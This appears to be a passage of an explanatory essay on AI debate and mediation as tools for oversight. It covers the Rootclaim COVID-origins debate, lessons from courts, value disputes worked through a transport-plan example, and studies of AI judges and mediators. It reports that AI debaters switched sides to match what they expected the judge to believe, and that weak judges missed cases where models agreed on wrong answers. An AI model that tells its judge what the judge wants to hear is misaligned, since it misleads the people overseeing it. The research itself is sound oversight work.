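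The two sides jointly chose two judges and paid them for their time. Will Van Treuren had a background in microbiology and immunology, and Eric Stansifer was an applied mathematician who had worked on viruses. They had to decide which explanation was more likely, not whether either had been proved. The debate ran to more than 15 hours of video over three sessions, with presentations, replies and questions from the judges. Yuri Deigin, a biotech entrepreneur, argued part of Rootclaim's case on the genetics of the virus.

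In February 2024, both judges decided for Miller and explained why at length. The market was central to the dispute. Many of the earliest known patients had worked there or lived nearby. Miller argued that this would be a remarkable coincidence if the virus had come from a laboratory elsewhere in the city. Rootclaim pointed to the coincidence of an outbreak in a city where scientists studied similar viruses, and to an unusual feature of the virus's genome that it thought researchers might have inserted. The judges found the evidence from the market more persuasive.

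Rootclaim did not change its mind. It argued that the judges had reasoned wrongly about probability, particularly by giving the market evidence far too much weight. It also objected that a live debate rewards whoever recalls the most details on the spot and leaves little chance to check a surprising claim before replying.

The objection about probability is hard to dismiss, whoever was right about the virus. Scott Alexander's *Practically-A-Book Review* (2024) compared probability calculations by the debaters, the judges and two observers, which spanned about 23 orders of magnitude. People who heard the same evidence could agree on the winner and still disagree enormously about how strong it was. Their verdicts are therefore better evidence of which side had the stronger case than of how confident anyone should be.

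The objection about live debate applies less to protocols with written turns. Even in those, a debater with more time or knowledge has an advantage, and Miller had prepared thoroughly. Rootclaim chose to take part and helped select the judges, so it could not easily blame a biased panel.

Later developments have not settled the matter. In September 2024, a genetic study in *Cell* by Crits-Christoph and colleagues found that animals capable of carrying the virus had been in the part of the market where much of the viral material turned up. In January 2025, the CIA said with low confidence that a research-related origin was more likely. A World Health Organization advisory group concluded in June 2025 that the available evidence pointed towards animals, but said it could not rule out a laboratory leak because China had not supplied important information, including genetic sequences from early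 patients and details of the laboratories' work.

Neither debater had that information, so the debate did not meet one of the conditions in the crate example. Both sides had strong reasons to find and present the public evidence, because their interests were opposed and the stake was large, but arguing could not produce records held by someone outside the debate.

### Ending a dispute and finding the truth

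Courts have to reach a decision even when the evidence is poor, and the decision has to last. If courts reopened every doubtful case, people couldn't rely on any judgment. Some rules therefore deliberately give up accuracy for finality. In the United States, for example, the state generally can't retry a person whom a jury has acquitted, even if new evidence shows that the person was guilty. A developer who uses debate verdicts to train a model doesn't have to decide every case or let a doubtful verdict stand.

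People, including those who lose, also have to accept the outcome as fair. Diamond and Zeisel report that Thibaut and Walker found students in the United States, England, France and Germany all preferred adversarial procedure when they could choose. In another of Thibaut and Walker's experiments, participants favoured it after experiencing a simulated trial. This preference is a good reason for a court to let both sides speak, but it isn't evidence that doing so makes verdicts more accurate. An AI debate could likewise reassure its audience without giving them a better answer.

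The most useful things AI debate can borrow from courts are the procedures around the argument: access to the same evidence, checks that don't depend on the judge noticing a lie, and a way to correct mistakes. Courts offer much less guidance on how accurate the verdicts will be, because they rarely learn the true answer and because parties settle most disputes before trial, which leaves a small and unusual selection of cases. Developers of AI debate, by contrast, can test the same protocol on thousands of questions with known answers before using it on a question whose answer is unknown.

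## Whether debate can decide disputes about values

The planners of the science court wanted to keep its hearings to facts. Most public decisions also depend on values, though, and people can disagree about values in more than one way. Suppose a city must choose between two transport plans. Plan A would close the centre to cars, and plan B would add roads and parking. Residents might disagree about any of these:

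| Kind of question | Example | What a correct verdict would be |
|---|---|---|
| A fact on which the choice depends | How much would plan A reduce air pollution? | The answer that matches what would happen |
| How an agreed standard applies | City policy guarantees "reasonable access" to the hospital. Is a 40-minute bus journey reasonable? | The answer the policy implies, as the people who adopted it would read it |
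| Which standard to use | How much should air quality count against access? | Philosophers disagree about whether there is one |

The pollution question is a factual dispute, and settling it could end the whole argument if residents disagreed only because they expected different effects. A verdict on the hospital question can also be right or wrong under the city's own policy. Experimenters could make an answer key by asking the policy's writers, but it would be least dependable for cases the writers never considered, and those cause the most disputes.

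Real debates mix questions of fact, interpretation and value. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, doubt that anyone can cleanly separate facts from values when training an AI system. A judge may prefer plan A because they expect cleaner air, read the hospital policy loosely, or care more about air than about access, and the verdict alone doesn't show which reason applied.

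### Fixing the weights decides the dispute

Now suppose two judges have settled everything except how much each goal should count. They agree on the scores out of ten, but one gives air quality a weight of 0.6 and access 0.4, and the other does the reverse:

| | Air quality | Access | Total if air counts for 0.6 | Total if air counts for 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 8 | 3 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| Plan B | 4 | 6 | 4.8 | 5.2 |

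The protocol could require every judge to use weights of 0.6 and 0.4. Any judge who accepted the scores would then choose plan A, however many times the city repeated the debate. But whoever set the weights would have settled the dispute beforehand, leaving the debaters to argue only about the scores. The scores also depend on values, since someone had to decide how large a fall in pollution deserves an 8.

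A debate could still answer the narrower question of which plan is better at a given weight for air quality. If that weight is *w*, plan A scores 8*w* + 3(1 − *w*) and plan B scores 4*w* + 6(1 − *w*). The scores are equal when *w* is 3/7, or about 43%. The judges can therefore agree that plan A is better for anyone who gives air quality more weight than that, and an opponent can check the claim and expose a mistake in it. The result may also shrink the dispute, because residents who put the weight at 50% and 80% will find that they want the same plan.

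Irving and colleagues let debaters admit that a question has no clear answer. In their holiday example, Alice could argue that Bali and Alaska are too dissimilar to compare. To win, Bob would have to name an advantage of Bali that Alice couldn't counter with an advantage of Alaska too different to compare. The judge has to reward such admissions sparingly, or debaters will learn to say that nothing can be known.

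The choice of weights is often the main issue in practice. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) describes how the United States changed its rules for allocating donated kidneys. The old rules took account of time on the waiting list and the years of life a transplant would add. Critics asked whether these rules were unfair to some groups and ignored medical urgency. After public consultation, officials adopted a formula that weighs ten variables. Doctors and patient groups widely praised it, but the process took 20 years.

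### Can a choice of weights be correct?

Some philosophers think that moral truths exist and that argument can uncover them. Their best evidence is moral change that looks like the correction of a mistake. Most people today would say that defenders of slavery were wrong, not just that they had different preferences. Opponents of slavery could also show that its defenders were breaking principles they claimed to hold. Debaters can be good at finding such inconsistencies, so on this view debate can help even with choosing standards.

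It is hard to know when a debate about values has found the truth. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined a perfect judge called Hercules. In *Scaling Laws* (Frazier and Cox, 2026), a podcast episode about AI in courts, the law professor Courtney Cox argues that nobody can simply build Hercules into a machine, because human judges are themselves often unsure what they ought to do. She also argues that people who say litigants have a right to the better decision, whether from a human or a machine, assume we know what "better" means. Experimenters have the same problem because they have no list of moral truths against which to score a judge.

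Irving and Askell don't rule out moral truth, but they say it isn't available as a target for training AI. They define the right answer as the one a person would give if they had their biases pointed out, all the world's knowledge available and unlimited time to think. Philosophers call this reflective equilibrium. On this view, people can be wrong about their own values. A resident who gives access most of the weight might change her mind if she learned what traffic fumes do to children near the main road. A debate would help by raising, in an hour, the considerations she would eventually have thought of herself.

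This account fits debate training better than the others do, because the training signal comes from human judgment and the aim is to improve that judgment. But it doesn't guarantee a single answer. Irving and Askell expect people and cultures to keep disagreeing even after reflection, and they are unsure whether the idea is well defined for real people. Duettmann (2023) allows in *The Human-AI Reflective Equilibrium* that there could be as many equilibria as individuals.

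Debate could also lead a judge away from what they would think on reflection. Irving and Askell suggest that debate will make judges less biased if they are willing to drop a bias once someone reveals it, but more biased if they enjoy hearing it confirmed. In 2018, Irving and colleagues had already asked whether people could be argued out of mistaken moral sentiments. They proposed choosing a subject on which people tend to be biased and measuring whether two or three steps of debate reduce the bias.

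When disagreement persists, Irving and Askell want an AI system to recognise this and choose an action that is reasonable whoever is right. Failing that, it should do nothing or ask people to deliberate further. They admit that this isn't always possible, since a driver whose brakes have failed has to swerve one way or the other. In the transport dispute, doing nothing also favours one side, because the pollution continues and the residents who care most about air lose.

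A third position is that debate only has to be a fair procedure, even if it can't find the right weights. People who will never agree still need one decision, and a fair hearing gives the losers a reason to accept it without changing their minds. An election, for example, binds those who voted for the other candidate without proving them wrong. But this leaves open who should judge. Voters can remove a city council but not an AI judge, or an anonymous person whom a developer pays to read debates, so such a judge would need some other claim to authority.

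Sceptics say that verdicts on values only reveal what the judge already values. The example of the two transport judges supports this view. Both heard the same debate, accepted the same scores and did the arithmetic correctly, but they chose different plans. If the sceptics are right, a developer who trains a model on such verdicts is teaching it the values of the people who happened to judge. The sceptics seem right about the choice of weights, at least until someone shows that judges with different values converge after hearing the same arguments. But not everything in a value dispute depends on the judge's values. A judge who gives air quality a weight of 0.6, accepts the scores and chooses plan B has made a mistake by their own standards, and an opponent could point it out.

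### AI debaters with no answer key

In the 2025 experiment by Carro and colleagues, AI debaters often switched to the side they expected the judge to favour. The researchers first asked each model for its view on 300 questions five times, then reworded the questions and kept the 145 on which every model's view stayed the same. A model that put duty above retribution, for example, might then read that the judge was vindictive. When the models chose a side without such a description, they rarely departed from their own view, so the description probably caused the switches.

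When a dispute is about how much weight to give competing values, a debater trained to win would have every reason to defend whatever the judge already believes, because the opponent may have nothing false to expose. In a factual dispute, the opponent can show that a flattering answer is false.

Carro and colleagues take the models' greater success when defending their own views as support for the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Another possible explanation is that the judge, a weaker AI model, already agreed with the debaters, so a debater defending its own view was also defending the judge's. AI models tend to share moral opinions. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), five leading models gave the same verdict on 79 of 100 moral scenarios.

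The judge's verdicts fit this explanation. Carro and colleagues measured how consistently it chose the same answer when different models argued about the same question:

| Format | Verdicts per question | Agreement on one answer | Expected from coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 8 | 77.7% | 64% |
| Sequential debate | 12 | 85.9% | 61% |
| Simultaneous debate | 24 | 84.5% | 58% |

The last column assumes that agreement means the share of verdicts for the more popular answer. Carro and colleagues conclude that the judge's prior beliefs played a substantial part in the verdicts. Another model compared individual arguments and rated those that went against a debater's own view as clearer and more relevant, even though debaters won less often with them. This suggests that something besides the quality of the arguments influenced the judge.

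The verdicts may also have been consistent because some of the questions had a much stronger case on one side. Recording the judge's opinion before each debate, and using judges who start with opposite opinions, would distinguish between the two explanations.

AI models can also influence each other's moral verdicts without any judge. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, took 1,000 everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing the ones that had divided the forum most. Pairs of models gave their verdicts at the same time, read each other's reasons and tried again, for up to four rounds. The table shows how often each model moved away from its first verdict:

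| Pair | Changes by the first model | Changes by the second model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.1% | 28.2% |
| GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.6% | 41.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash | 34.1% | 33.3% |

GPT-4.1 gave way easily when the models took turns, although it looks immovable here. The pair agreed within one round on nearly 90% of dilemmas when Claude spoke first, but on only about 40% when GPT-4.1 did. The dilemmas were the same, so agreement between these models is poor evidence that one had convinced the other.

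Pairs of models that disagreed at first and ended in agreement also came to cite more of the same values. That could mean that one model had changed its verdict because of the other's reasons, or that it had copied the reasons along with the verdict. Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran each debate only once, and newer models may behave differently.

### What researchers can measure instead

Researchers can still measure how far judges agree, but an overall score can hide disagreement on hard cases. The five models that judged 100 scenarios had an overall agreement of about 0.78, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, but most of that came from easy cases. They split on 21 scenarios, including whether to torture someone to find a bomb and other problems that philosophers have long disputed. Researchers who want to know whether debate can settle value disputes should report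 such cases separately.

Judges can disagree often without making mistakes. Suppose 70% of the city's residents give air quality enough weight to prefer plan A. Three residents chosen at random to judge the debate would all agree only 37% of the time, and the majority would choose plan B about 22% of the time. More careful judging wouldn't change these figures, because the split reflects what residents want. In a factual dispute, the split would be error to average away.

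Stability is a better test, because a verdict shouldn't depend on details nobody thinks matter. Researchers can swap the sides, reword the question or move the instructions, then see whether the verdict changes. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), surface changes reversed between 13% and 27% of the moral verdicts of reasoning models, which write out their thinking before answering. The model that appeared to deliberate the most was the least stable.

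Irving and Askell suggest a similar test, based on an experiment in which researchers sent about 5,000 résumés to real employers. Employers responded at different rates to otherwise identical résumés depending on whether the name sounded white or African American. Researchers could test a debate about whom to interview in the same way, by changing only the applicant's name. They wouldn't need to know which applicant deserved an interview, only that the name shouldn't affect the verdict. The test can reveal prejudice, but a verdict that passes it may still be wrong.

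Whether the losers accept a verdict matters most to people who judge it by the fairness of the procedure. Researchers could ask both sides beforehand whether they consider the rules fair, then ask the losers afterwards whether they will abide by the result. Neither Carro and colleagues nor Sachdeva and van Nuenen could measure acceptance, because nobody in their experiments had anything at stake. Debating tournaments don't measure it either, because their verdicts on value motions rank the teams without settling the motion. Acceptance matters little unless it is voluntary and informed, since a persuasive AI system might talk people into accepting a bad decision.

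### Looking for agreement instead of a winner

Some researchers would rather have the two sides work out their disagreement than compete for a verdict. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, two AI models that have given different answers look for the crux, the premise or step on which they differ. Each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and a weaker model then gives the final answer.

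The researchers tested this on 620 difficult exam questions on which exactly one of the two models was right:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Two advisers who don't interact | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| Always using the answer of the better model in each pair | 64.6% |

Disagreement resolution easily beat debate, which did no better than choosing at random between the two proposed answers. But the judge accepted the models' agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases, so it provided hardly any supervision. When both models settled on the wrong answer, which the researchers call an agreement trap, the judge almost never caught it. Stronger judges did slightly better with debate. The method also assumes the models are honest.

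These were all factual questions, so the results don't show that the method works for disputes about values. Searching for a crux could still be useful in those disputes, because the two transport judges would learn that they differ only about the weights. It would be much less useful for two AI models to agree on those weights, since their agreement gives the residents no reason to accept the same weights.

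The Habermas Machine, an AI mediator from Google DeepMind, starts from the opinions of the people who disagree. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker et al., 2024) reports tests of it in Britain, usually with groups of five. Each person privately writes an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. One language model drafts many possible group statements, and another predicts how each member would rank them. The system counts the predicted rankings as votes and shows the group the top drafts, which the members then rank themselves. They criticise the winning draft, and the system revises it.

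Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. The mediators were other participants with some training and a bonus for success, so the result doesn't show that the system can outdo professionals. In one set of groups, the share of groups whose members all took the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. People who only read and rated each other's opinions came no closer together, so the mediation itself seems to have caused the increase in agreement. Among 200 participants representative of the British population, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, but opinions on Brexit didn't change.

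A mediator of this kind could pressure minorities to give in. Tessler and colleagues found that opinion moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority. But the revised statements gave minority opinions a weight of about 36%, although minorities made up 29% of group members on average. Members could also endorse a statement that recorded where they still disagreed. The system doesn't check facts, so a group can agree on a false belief.

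According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe argues that designing a system to maximise consensus may conflict with the purpose of deliberation, and that Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher the system is named after, did not say that discussion should be steered towards consensus.

The mediator also depends on a choice of standard for picking the winning statement. Suppose five people would rate one statement 9, 9, 9, 9 and 1, and another 6, 6, 6, 6 and 5. The first has the higher average, 7.4 against 5.8, and would win a vote. A rule that protects the least satisfied person would pick the second. Researchers tried both kinds of rule in an earlier version of the system.

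Larger groups would make the mediator harder to supervise. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* points out that it is already difficult to tell whether a statement based on 1,000 opinions reflects what people wrote. The paper suggests dividing people into tables of ten and combining the results in stages that participants can inspect, or having AI systems criticise or debate the statement. Debate could help a mediator here, because whether a statement represents the opinions behind it is largely a factual question.

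Participants would still have to read and write a great deal, so *Habermolt* (2026) explores having AI representatives deliberate for them. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) found that groups of AI models standing in for human participants reached more agreement than the people had, which is a reason for caution.

### When mediation suits a dispute better

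Mediation has an advantage over debate when the parties can change the options. Suppose someone proposes plan C, which scores 6 on air quality and 5 on access. The judge who favours air quality gives it 5.6, less than plan A's 6.0 but well above plan B's 4.8. The judge who favours access gives it 5.4, more than either original plan. A debate between A and B could not have produced plan C, because its rules allow only two answers. Mediation also makes sense when the people affected can take part and will have to keep dealing with each other afterwards.

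A verdict is more suitable when the parties share a standard but disagree about how it applies, as with the hospital policy. It also works when one side refuses to negotiate or a deadline is close. Some claims shouldn't be open to compromise. If the city has promised disabled residents access to the hospital, a statement that most people endorse can't replace a ruling on whether a plan keeps that promise.

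The city could hold debates on what each plan would do and whether it meets the hospital policy, then use mediation to look for a plan that people with different priorities can accept. If they still disagree about how to weigh those priorities, a vote would be a more legitimate way to decide than a debate judge's ruling, because it counts the priorities of everyone who has to live with the result.
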